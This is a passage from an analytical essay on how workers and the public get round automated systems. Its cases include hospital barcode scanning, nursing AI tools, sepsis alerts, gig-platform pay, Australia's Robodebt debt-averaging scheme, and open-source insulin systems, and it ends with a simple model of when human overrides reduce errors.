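*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known study of how nurses get round this check. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and managers at five American hospitals, and analysed logs of the alerts that nurses had overridden. They also took part in one hospital's failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff list the ways a process can go wrong and the consequences. The data covered nearly 308,000 medication administrations, according to Today's Hospitalist's *study finds big gaps in barcode safety*.

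The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Nurses left out steps, did them in the wrong order or added unauthorised ones. Some stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, and some carried several patients' prescanned medicines on one cart.

They also found 31 causes. Some were technical, such as flat batteries, unreliable wireless connections and barcodes that were smudged, missing or hidden under another label. Others came from how the hospital organised the work. Pharmacies sent up medicines without barcodes, and nurses had to wake sleeping patients to scan a wristband before starting an intravenous drug. In most cases the nurse wants to give a medicine the software would approve but cannot get it to do so, and few of the causes involve a nurse who disagrees with the software.

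Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2 per cent of patients and 10.3 per cent of medicines. Those figures exclude cases where a nurse scans a sticker on a cart, because the software records an ordinary successful scan. The researchers could find such workarounds only by watching people or asking them.

Barcode scanning was still fairly new in 2008, when just over a fifth of American hospitals used it. Better equipment has not removed the problems. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites an observational study by Mulac and colleagues that found the problems were still rampant. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interviews and observations, again lists unusable barcodes, inflexible software and interruptions among the barriers.

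### How a spare label defeats the check

Suppose a nurse has morning medicines for two men in neighbouring rooms. One is asleep with his wristband under the blanket, and the other's wristband got soaked in the shower and no longer scans. The nurse has printed a spare barcode label for each man and stuck both labels to the cart.

In the corridor, the nurse scans the first man's label, and the software opens his list. The nurse scans his blood thinner and, once the software confirms that it matches the order, drops the tablet into a cup. The nurse then does the same for the second man's blood pressure tablet. By five past eight, the software has recorded two correct doses, although neither man has received his tablet yet.

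The nurse doesn't have to wake the first man or wait for a new wristband for the second, so the round stays on schedule. If the nurse takes each cup to the right room, both patients get what the doctor ordered.

But the scan was meant to link a medicine to the person about to swallow it, and scanning the wristband does this because the patient is wearing it. When the nurse scans the label on the cart instead, the software can confirm only that the tablet belongs to the name on the label, which the nurse already knew. If a relative stops the nurse in the corridor and the cups get switched, the second man swallows the blood thinner and no alarm sounds. A doctor who cancels the order at ten past eight will be too late to stop the dose through the software.

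The record makes the mistake harder to correct. It shows that each man received the right medicine, so if the second man starts to bleed that evening, a doctor reading his chart has no reason to suspect a blood thinner. A nurse who skipped the scan would at least have left a gap in the record.

Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, describes a related workaround from when it introduced its first barcode system. A medicine's label was smudged, so the nurse copied one from the prescribing software. The scan then compared the prescription with a copy of itself, so it would have shown a match no matter what was in the packet.

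Nurses come to trust the practice because most mornings the cups go to the right rooms. Evidence of its risks comes from four Dutch hospitals, where observers accompanied nurses between 2014 and 2016. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses these observations to look for conditions that make workarounds more likely. Willem van der Veen and colleagues had already published the main results in 2018, finding at least one workaround in 63 per cent of 5,793 administrations. The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. Part of this association may arise because a missing medicine or a chaotic shift can cause both workarounds and errors. Even so, the association is hard to reconcile with the view that nurses depart from the procedure only when it is safe.

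### Professional judgement and patient safety

Katia Dupret, who studies working life at Roskilde University in Denmark, takes a more favourable view of workarounds. In *Working around technologies*, Dupret (2017) argues that health professionals who avoid a technology may still be doing their job. They may be responding to something the designers did not foresee, and the workaround can then be a sign of ethical judgement. Dupret connects this with invisible work, which an organisation depends on but leaves out of its official accounts. A later paper by Dupret and Friborg, which includes cases from Danish geriatric and psychiatric care, goes further and calls some workarounds "a paramount sign of ethically based professional competency".

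Patient-safety organisations focus on the harm that a missed check can do. ECRI, an American non-profit, listed barcode workarounds among its top ten patient-safety concerns for 2024 and warned that they could be deadly, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024). This view doesn't require doubting the nurse's motives, since even a conscientious nurse can mix up two medication cups.

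The two views rest on different kinds of evidence. Dupret's cases show that a workaround can reflect good judgement, but not how often it does. The Dutch error counts cover thousands of doses, but they do not show what would have happened to a particular patient if the nurse had followed the rules. When a prescription had expired and no doctor was available, the Australian nurses sometimes had to choose between withholding a medicine the patient needed and giving it without a valid order.

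It seems more useful to ask what a nurse does in place of the skipped check. The colleague at the door takes the place of the cart and reads from the same current chart. The label on the cart takes the place of the wristband but cannot identify the patient. In other shortcuts, nothing replaces the check. Certain medicines required two nurses to check the dose and watch the patient receive it, but the second nurse sometimes signed when the medicine was prepared and never went to the bedside. Dupret's argument fits the use of a colleague at the door well, but it fits signing without going to the bedside badly.

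The nurses were divided about workarounds, describing them as the mark of an expert but also as "dodgy" and "naughty". Some denied using them although the researchers had watched them do so. They thought managers quietly expected them to break certain rules but would not defend them after an accident. One hospital put casual staff in charge of the medicine keys against its own policy, and a casual nurse there expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong. Nurses on one strict ward reportedly worked through their breaks and stayed late to follow every rule.

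### Mandated data in Canadian social services

Governments and funders require social service staff to enter data in particular systems. *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (*Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*, 2026) examines how people work around these requirements in Canadian child welfare and homelessness organisations, where much of the infrastructure for delivering services has become digital over the past decade. The researchers observed the work and held focus groups with 25 people. They used institutional ethnography, which begins with what people do each day and traces how rules and forms written elsewhere shape it. This method suits the subject because a caseworker who keeps a private list may be responding to a reporting requirement set by people who have never met the clients. The subtitle includes the phrase "rethinking digital infrastructure", which implies that the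 systems should change as well as the staff.

Related Canadian research suggests why staff would want their own records. Ontario requires its child welfare agencies to use an information system called CPIN. *Data Justice for Youth in Care* (Research for Social Change Lab, 2023) reports that staff at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto asked for CPIN to be more intuitive, and that managers wanted to run direct queries and monitor trends. A manager who cannot get a simple count from the official system has a reason to keep a spreadsheet. Checking the spreadsheet is quick, but it holds information about families that other staff may not know is there, and its figures can come to differ from those in the official system.

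Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, point out that emergency shelter workers already face burnout and trauma, and that technology designed for other settings adds to the strain. They describe situations in which staff may resist automating a decision about a client, and argue for tools that fit how staff already make decisions.

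These habits affect any automated system that later uses the data. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, which studied frontline staff in Toronto, criticises AI developers for making assumptions about how such data are produced. If a shelter worker keeps the most important facts about a client in a notebook or passes them on at the end of a shift, a model trained on the official records will be trained without those facts. Staff may then go back to their notebooks because the model's scores leave out what they know.

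### Scheduling, charting and monitoring nurses

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report on hospital nursing. The report begins with a night in the life of a nurse called Susan. She had asked not to work that shift but could not find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her with an alert, and she spends part of the night correcting AI-written summaries. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

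Wells and Park based Susan, who is fictional, on the experiences of several nurses, so her night cannot show how common any of these problems are or whether one person would meet them all in a shift. The report's inventory of tools comes from industry and news sources, focus groups with nurses, and workshop feedback. The report then examines three products in depth: Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients, and Epic's software for charting.

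Specific complaints from named nurses are easiest to find for Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the software company Palantir and uses in more than 130 hospitals. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses who took part in the AI Now research said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, told Wired that she had requested 50 shifts over four months and that the software had given her different ones more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises the Wired article, adds that nurses now spend more time trading shifts and appealing against their schedules.

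Trading shifts gives nurses back some control over their time. It does less for patients, because a swap does not add anyone to a short-staffed shift. Retzloff recalled recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, a problem that private swaps among the five of them would not have eased. She had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided the other nurses.

HCA says that nursing leaders, not the Timpani software, make the final scheduling decisions. Even if leaders formally have that authority, a nurse on the ward may find nobody willing or able to change a shift. But Wired spoke to only six nurses, one of them a leader in National Nurses United, a union campaigning against the tool. Their accounts show that some nurses have to work around Timpani, though they don't establish whether it makes worse schedules than HCA's managers did before.

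Charting software could make some separate records unnecessary. Nurses often write on paper during a shift because typing at the bedside takes too long. In a version that Epic was testing in 2025, a nurse records the conversation with the patient on a phone, and the software adds relevant details, such as a pain score, to the draft record. The nurse reviews the entries before filing them, according to the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* (2025). This removes the delay between giving care and recording it, but the nurse now has to catch the software's mistakes instead of writing from memory. A hurried nurse could approve an entry without reading it, and it would be filed unchecked under the nurse's name.

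Late charting also matters where software uses the chart to estimate how much care patients need. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by National Nurses United, half said their employers used such software. Of those, 69 per cent said their own assessments differed from the computed ones, according to the Advisory Board (2024). The respondents were members of the union and may not be typical. Still, they plausibly attributed the disagreement to the software's reliance on real-time charting, which they called unrealistic with their patient loads.

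When nurses work around the software by charting late, they can worsen the shortage of time that made them do it. Suppose a patient deteriorates at two in the afternoon, and the nurse spends the next three hours at the bedside and enters the data at five. If the hospital plans the evening shift at four, the software still has the patient listed as stable and may recommend too few nurses. The evening nurses then have even less time to chart. The nurse was surely right to put the patient first, but the record was out of date when the ward most needed help.

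Monitoring may change how openly nurses keep separate records and act outside the system. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65 per cent of hospital nursing staff said their behaviour was being tracked. Closer tracking could expose dangerous shortcuts, but it could also push nurses towards paper and conversation, which the software cannot track.

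### The phone calls behind a sepsis alert

Working outside a system can also make the system usable. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins documented this in *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society. They studied Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning tool that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early.

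A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which looks after patients who are getting worse, watched the risk scores on a tablet from elsewhere in the hospital. When a patient's risk was high, the nurse phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The hospital did not send the alerts straight to emergency doctors because they already received too many.

A doctor who got a call from an unfamiliar nurse about an unexplained score had little reason to act on it, so nurses did more than their assigned task of passing on a warning. They read the patient's chart before calling so that they could discuss the case. They learned when a busy doctor was likely to listen, and they chose their words carefully, because a nurse suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor reversed the usual hierarchy. Nobody had planned this work or set aside time for it. Elish and Watkins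 call it repair work because it mended working relationships that the new tool had disrupted. Saxena and Guha later used the same term for the adjusted foster care scores.

The phone call was part of the official design rather than a workaround, but the nurses informally added what the score lacked: a reason, a chance to ask questions and a second professional's opinion. These additions left little trace, so a log could show that a doctor began treatment after a call, but not whether the score or the nurse's reading of the chart had persuaded the doctor. A hospital that judged the tool by its results alone might conclude that the software worked and buy it for a ward with no nurses to make the calls. The study explains how staff made the tool usable, but it was not designed to measure whether more patients survived.

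Sepsis tools can also save work. Nurses at the University of California describe a model that helps them rule out emergency patients who are not at serious risk, so they no longer have to put everyone through a long protocol. It matters whether a hospital counts both the work a tool creates and the work it removes. The issue was still being discussed in November 2026, when Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, spoke to Hagland (2026) about sepsis alerts and the extra work of new tools in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*.

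### How organisations can learn from workarounds

Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen (2020), in *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations*, studied nine workarounds in three organisations. They found that workarounds began as temporary fixes and spread when colleagues saw or heard about them. With suitable management, a workaround could become official practice or lead the organisation to change the software. Otherwise, it could change working practices without managers noticing.

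Analysts can find some workarounds by searching the system's logs, which record who did what and when. In conformance checking, an analyst compares the recorded sequence of actions with the prescribed one and looks for mismatches. For example, a barcode log might show scans by one nurse for patients in three separate rooms within twenty seconds, which suggests that the nurse scanned labels on a cart. This method finds only what the software records, so it would miss a bed number written on an alcohol wipe or a conversation at the door. It also doesn't show why someone departed from the procedure.

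Once managers understand a workaround, they can sometimes write it into the rules. A hospital could make the colleague at the door the standard procedure for isolation rooms and schedule a second nurse for it. Managers can also remove the cause of a workaround. After one unreadable barcode led to a workaround, Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* recommended printing the number beneath the code large enough for a person to read. Koppel and colleagues concluded more generally that following the policy should be easier than departing from it.

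*Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) follows one such redesign at a medium-sized hospital. The title refers to the tracks people wear across a lawn, which architects can use to decide where to pave. Doctors at the hospital had no time to finish their notes during the day, so they copied patient records to USB sticks and completed them at home. This broke the hospital's privacy policy, and a lost stick could have exposed the records. When the IT department disabled the USB ports, the doctors emailed the records to themselves. The department could not block email because the hospital needed it for other work.

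The IT department next tried to find out what the doctors needed. Doctors had begun to use a spare field in the software, which they called the "VIP flag", to mark records that were especially sensitive or belonged to well-known people. They informally agreed not to take flagged records home. The department accepted this use of the field rather than suppress it. Wiesche and colleagues report that the doctors kept to the agreement, the risk fell significantly and no further workaround appeared.

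A car manufacturer in the same study took the opposite course. Its engineers left their workstations unlocked to avoid logging in many times a day, so the IT department required an ID card in a slot on the machine. Engineers reported their cards lost, got new ones and left the old ones in the slots. When inspectors began to confiscate the cards, some engineers snapped them so that the piece in the slot hardly showed. After each new control, engineers still faced repeated logins, and the unlocked machines became harder to find.

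The hospital's solution was a compromise, since records without a flag still went home on private computers, against a policy the hospital had not changed. The researchers based their account of the lower risk on interviews with eight doctors and two IT staff, and did not count how many records left the building before and after. They interviewed no patients, whose privacy the original rule was meant to protect.

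## Workarounds by people who have no power to override

The IT department eventually asked the hospital doctors who took records home what they needed. Many people subject to automated systems cannot override them and have no such contact with those who run them. A ride-hail driver cannot change the fare on the screen. A bank adviser may have to deliver a loan refusal that nobody in the branch can reverse, and a benefit claimant may know the system only from a letter demanding money. They can still decide which jobs to take, how to explain a decision or whether to contest it, and some patients have built their own system.

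### Drivers, couriers and freelancers

Companies such as Uber use software to offer work, set pay and collect customers' ratings, a practice that researchers call algorithmic management. Drivers have no control over the calculations, but no trip can go ahead until a driver accepts it, so many of their tactics consist of refusing work.

Members of #DeclineNow, an online group of couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash, urged one another to refuse any order that paid less than about $7, Bloomberg reported in 2021. DoorDash raised its offer when couriers kept turning an order down, so enough refusals could lift the pay. But the courier who accepted the higher offer might not be one who had refused the lower one, and anyone short of money had a reason to accept early.

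Drivers can also trigger surge pricing, which raises fares when an app detects too few drivers for the number of passengers. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting for a flight to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then returned when the fare had risen. Like the caseworkers who adjusted foster care scores, they changed the information the software used, and passengers paid the higher fares.

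*The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman's study of a large freelance platform, describes how freelancers responded to a new rating score whose criteria the platform kept secret. Some experimented to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform so that the score had less to measure. Freelancers can also take a client off the platform, which avoids both the rating and the commission, but they give up the platform's help if the client doesn't pay and may lose their accounts for breaking its rules.

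These workarounds require some idea of how the software behaves, which workers get largely from one another. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) uses interviews with Uber drivers and posts from their online forums to identify ways of regaining autonomy, including guessing how the system worked and gaming it. The drivers worked in New York and London, and the researchers analysed thousands of posts, according to *Gig economy study* (Cotton, 2019). The theories drivers share on forums are hard to check. Allegheny County's screeners could rerun a case with one relative removed, but a driver who gets a poor offer after declining two trips cannot find out what would have happened after accepting them. The forums may matter even when the theories are wrong, because the stories drivers tell there encourage them to act together, according to research covered by Personnel Today.

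Workers have the most room to resist before they accept a job. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Lindsey Cameron and Rahman's comparison of two large platforms, found that workers had less room at each later stage of the work. Call-centre staff in older studies could cut off a rude caller in ways that managers could not track, but a ride-hail driver who is curt with a passenger may get a bad rating, which the software then uses.

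In *The Making of the Good Bad Job* (2024), a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing, Cameron also asked why many drivers like this work. Some drivers generally followed the app's prompts, which Cameron calls engagement tactics. Others used deviance tactics, manipulating their inputs to the system. They might turn the app on and off, move to a busier area or decline several rides in a row to push up the surge price, according to an interview with Cameron in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. Despite these nearly opposite approaches, both groups came to see themselves as skilful and put effort into the work. Both also stayed online, which the company wanted.

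Cameron's argument makes it hard to treat every trick as resistance, but a driver who holds out for a better fare does earn more on that trip. These gains are small, and the company can remove them by changing the formula. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) examined such a change with drivers, union organisers and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers get their data. The researchers analysed 1.5 million British trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which made pay less predictable from trip to trip. After the change, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share rose and drivers spent longer waiting for jobs, a pattern no driver could have seen from one phone. The drivers had volunteered their data and may not be typical, and other changes in the market could explain part of the result.

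### Experts who explain decisions they did not make

Some professionals can no longer override an automated system but still have to face the client. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compare three such groups: loan consultants at a German bank with about 135,000 employees, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company with about 3,000, and recruiters at a consumer goods company with over 200,000. Each researcher studied one of the workplaces, at various times between October 2018 and January 2025. Together they spent about 380 days observing and held about 140 interviews and informal conversations, some with clients.

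At the bank, managers handed loan decisions to a machine-learning tool in 2017. A consultant entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons that often baffled the consultants. One consultant could not understand how an applicant with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

Consultants kept this page from the customer and gave reasons of their own. One found it convenient to blame a new income threshold caused by inflation, asking, "How should the customer know?" In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer did not know about.

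Mayer and colleagues call this masking. It protected the consultant's standing but harmed the customer, because a customer who looks for a credit entry that may not exist cannot correct or challenge the real reason for the refusal. Customers rarely objected, because they applied for a loan only once every few years, assumed the consultant knew best, and could try another bank.

The seed sorters began in the same way. They had judged seeds by eye and hand until the company installed machines that scanned and sorted each seed immediately, so the sorters had no chance to overturn a decision. When supply chain managers asked why a machine had rejected so many seeds, sorters blamed colour or size, even if the model had used something else. But the managers needed to know which country a batch would suit, and they came back with complaints.

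So the sorters studied the machines' images and ran small projects comparing image patterns with how the seeds grew. They learned, for example, that uneven chlorophyll could mean uneven germination, and began to explain such patterns at weekly meetings. The managers came to depend on these explanations, partly to answer buyers who complained. The sorters still could not change a decision, though this may not have harmed the seeds. One admitted disagreeing with the machine's decision and then hearing from buyers that the seed was good.

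Recruiters welcomed a tool that scored candidates' personalities, because senior managers had never much respected the recruiters' judgement. They put the scores on their slides, until managers began to ask whether 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months redesigning the report with the developers. They wrote a description for each score, chose which employees to compare candidates with and had the software suggest interview questions about weak traits. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but cited her score, the highest in the group, as a reason to hire her.

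The recruiters had regained some influence over hiring without altering a score. But they presented the report as neutral output, so a manager would not think to ask who had picked the comparison group. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, this makes tracing harder.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to how much clients valued the experts' knowledge and how often clients and experts met. Repeated contact plausibly explains why the sorters improved and the loan consultants did not, but the three workplaces differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Mayer and colleagues also judge explanations largely by whether clients accepted them. They describe only one of the three groups, the sorters, as testing its explanations against what happened later.

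### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Claimants in Australia's Robodebt scheme had no expert to explain the decision. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. The royal commission into the scheme describes the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

People on income support declared their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The department compared these declarations with the income employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a longer period. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period, often a full year. It then treated any fortnight in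 which the average exceeded the permitted earnings as an overpayment.

Suppose someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly declares no income and receives benefits. The person then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software calculates a debt of

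13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850,

and a 10 per cent penalty would add A$585. The person owes nothing, and every figure that the software used is correct.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and left claimants to prove they owed nothing. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

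### What claimants and staff tried

Claimants hunted for old payslips to challenge their Robodebt debts. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back five years or more. Some employers had closed or refused to help, and some claimants did not want a former employer to know they had been on benefits. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters and told staff to send people back to the website. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence that Centrelink also refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements. Some people paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt or could not face the process.

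Staff objected from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014 an assistant director in the department's compliance branch raised concerns about the lack of testing. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was one of several public servants who told the commission that their concerns had not been taken seriously. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes anonymous submissions from others. One group had called averaging illegal at staff meetings, and managers told them to "shut up and just do our job". One employee resigned, and another stopped questioning decisions that were plainly wrong.

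One former employee described a client who threatened suicide over a debt of A$10,000. Centrelink cancelled the debt within about 55 minutes, while the client stayed on the phone. If this anonymous account is accurate, somebody at the agency could cancel a debt almost at once, but ordinary claimants had no way to reach that person. The cancellation did not help anyone else whose income the software had averaged.

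### Why the scheme survived its defeats

Claimants who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes won. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases as directed but kept averaging for everyone else. It should have referred such rulings to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, so that the government could appeal or change course, but it mostly did not. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other claimants could not easily learn of the rulings.

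The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the usual watchdog, also failed. In April 2017 it reported that the scheme's rules matched the legislation, and ministers cited this against critics for years. Officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of earlier legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while the government was preparing the scheme in 2015. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but found too little admissible evidence for criminal charges.

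In 2019 two claimants took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. Rather than defend averaging and risk a ruling, the department chose to use other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping that the case would end. According to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023), it did so partly because of an affidavit from Masterton's solicitor, and the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was incredulous that this had counted for more than claimants' own word.

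But the Masterton case led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and this time the court declared that averaged income data was not enough to prove a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel a further A$1.751 billion in debts.

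On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, with the first payments expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants had registered. If all of them qualify, the average payment would be about A$3,800.

### Patients who built their own insulin systems

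Some patients took control by writing the software themselves. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to supply it day and night. Too much can make them lose consciousness, and too little damages the body over time. By the early 2010s, many wore a sensor that measured their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivered insulin, but most had to read the sensor and adjust the pump by hand, even at night.

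Dana Lewis, an American patient, slept through her glucose sensor's alarm. In 2013 she and Scott Leibrand wrote software to make the alarm louder, then extended the software to predict her glucose and control her insulin pump. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, and other patients built their own versions. Early users needed certain older pumps with a security weakness that let an outside device send commands to the pump.

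Every few minutes, the software reads the sensor, estimates how much insulin is still active, predicts where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump's background dose. In OpenAPS, each adjustment expires after a short time, so if the connection fails, the pump returns to the rate the patient and doctor programmed. Users choose the glucose target and the maximum dose, and can inspect the code. They make fewer decisions from hour to hour than when they managed their doses by hand, but have more say over the rules the software follows.

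The main trial is *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, which Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published in 2022. They randomly assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to use either an open-source system or a sensor and pump without such automation for 24 weeks. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61.2 to 71.2 per cent in the open-source group and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 per cent in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Two people using the open-source system withdrew because of connection problems.

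This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about the risks of building a system at home, because the researchers supplied the equipment, including a newer pump, and supported the participants. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare accident. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against combining devices in ways it had not authorised, after a patient using such a system received an insulin overdose. The trial also did not compare the open-source system with commercial automated ones, which many patients can now get.

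Some workarounds remove human attention instead of restoring it. For example, some drivers defeat the checks meant to keep them watching the road. In *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues warn more generally that non-technical users may push a system beyond its intended limits.

### When the rule itself changes

The insulin users are unusual because they could rewrite the rule, at least for themselves. Most people without an override can change only how far the rule affects them. A courier who declines a low-paying order does not change the pay formula, and a freelancer who moves a client off the platform still has a secret score there. Escaping a bad rule can even help it survive. Each time someone won an appeal, the Australian department corrected that person's debt but kept using averaging, and the correction took the person best placed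 to challenge the method out of the dispute.

Litigation changed the rule when the result applied to more than one person. The Amato declaration rejected averaging as proof in general, and the class action covered people who had never appealed. Both test cases depended on free representation from Victoria Legal Aid, since few people would pay a lawyer to contest a debt smaller than the fee. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with wider implications, and that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts. Either step would make a shared fault easier to recognise before thousands of people had contested it separately.

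A court can also change one rule but leave in place the one that troubles people most. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers, entitled to paid holiday and rest breaks. The ruling did not give them a say in how the app set fares, and Uber introduced dynamic pricing afterwards. Drivers and unions can use the 2025 analysis of British trips as evidence when they bargain, but Uber still controls the fare formula.

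Outside the courts, the success of collective action depends on how much the organisation needs the people involved. Drivers at an airport can raise fares for a few minutes by going offline together, because passengers are waiting. To keep fares high, they would have to stay offline for longer and lose income, while other drivers came to collect the higher fares. Patients had a more lasting effect by showing that their design worked. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on one that patients had built, so part of their workaround became an authorised product.

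Laws can make individual cases easier to win without changing the software's criteria. Some American states now require platforms to hear appeals from drivers whose accounts they have closed, and to pay lost earnings if the closure was wrong. Organisers then have to work out what each driver would have earned. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool for this, which its designers developed with a drivers' union in Washington State. A driver who wins gets the account back and some money. The platform can keep using the same software to decide whom to remove next, though repeated claims would make wrongful closures more expensive.

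## Whether human corrections make decisions better

People sometimes fix a system's mistakes, as when a driver wins back an account or a screener spares a family a pointless investigation, and sometimes overrule a system that was right. Researchers have to count both to judge whether corrections help overall, because people who are good at spotting mistakes can still do more harm than good by overruling correct decisions.

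### Counting repaired and spoiled decisions

Take a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to investigate a report, and suppose for now that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. People override O of its outputs, and a share p of these overrides hit outputs that were wrong. Each of the pO right overrides removes an error, and each of the other (1 − p)O turns a correct decision into a wrong one. The total number of errors therefore changes by

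(1 − p)O − pO = O(1 − 2p).

Human corrections reduce errors if more than half of them are right and increase errors if fewer than half are. Hospital reviewers who judge whether doctors were right to dismiss medication alerts are in effect estimating this share.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Staff override 150 of its decisions, 60 of which were wrong. The overrides correct 60 errors but introduce 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130. The staff are better than chance at spotting mistakes, since overriding 150 cases at random would catch only about 15. But the system is right so often that the staff add more errors by overruling a tenth of its 900 correct decisions than they remove by catching most of its mistakes.

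The same staff would improve the decisions of a less accurate system. If it got 300 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and they again caught 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and overruled 10 per cent of the correct ones, they would fix 180 errors and introduce 70, reducing the total from 300 to 190. So if a software update makes a system more accurate, staff who now reduce errors may start to increase them, even though their skill hasn't changed.

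### When one mistake is worse than the other

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If an agency closes a report about a child in danger, the child may be badly hurt. A needless investigation frightens a family and takes up a caseworker's time. Suppose one missed child is as bad as c needless investigations. A worker who investigates a report that the system would have closed prevents a miss with probability p and causes a needless investigation with probability 1 − p. On average this is worth doing if

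pc > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + c).

If c is 5, a worker who investigates a report that the system would have closed needs to be right only one time in six. A worker who closes a report that the system would have investigated has to be right more than five times in six.

If all 150 overrides in the example had led to investigations, staff would have prevented 60 misses and caused 90 needless investigations. Total errors would have risen by 30, but at c = 5 the overrides would still have done more good than harm. Much therefore depends on who chooses c. A parent who has been through a needless investigation may well choose a lower value than an agency that fears another child's death.

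### Outcomes that nobody observes

To calculate p, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and often nobody does. A court finds out whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but when a judge rejects a recommendation to release and keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back. In child protection, an agency that closes a report may hear nothing more about a child who is still being hurt.

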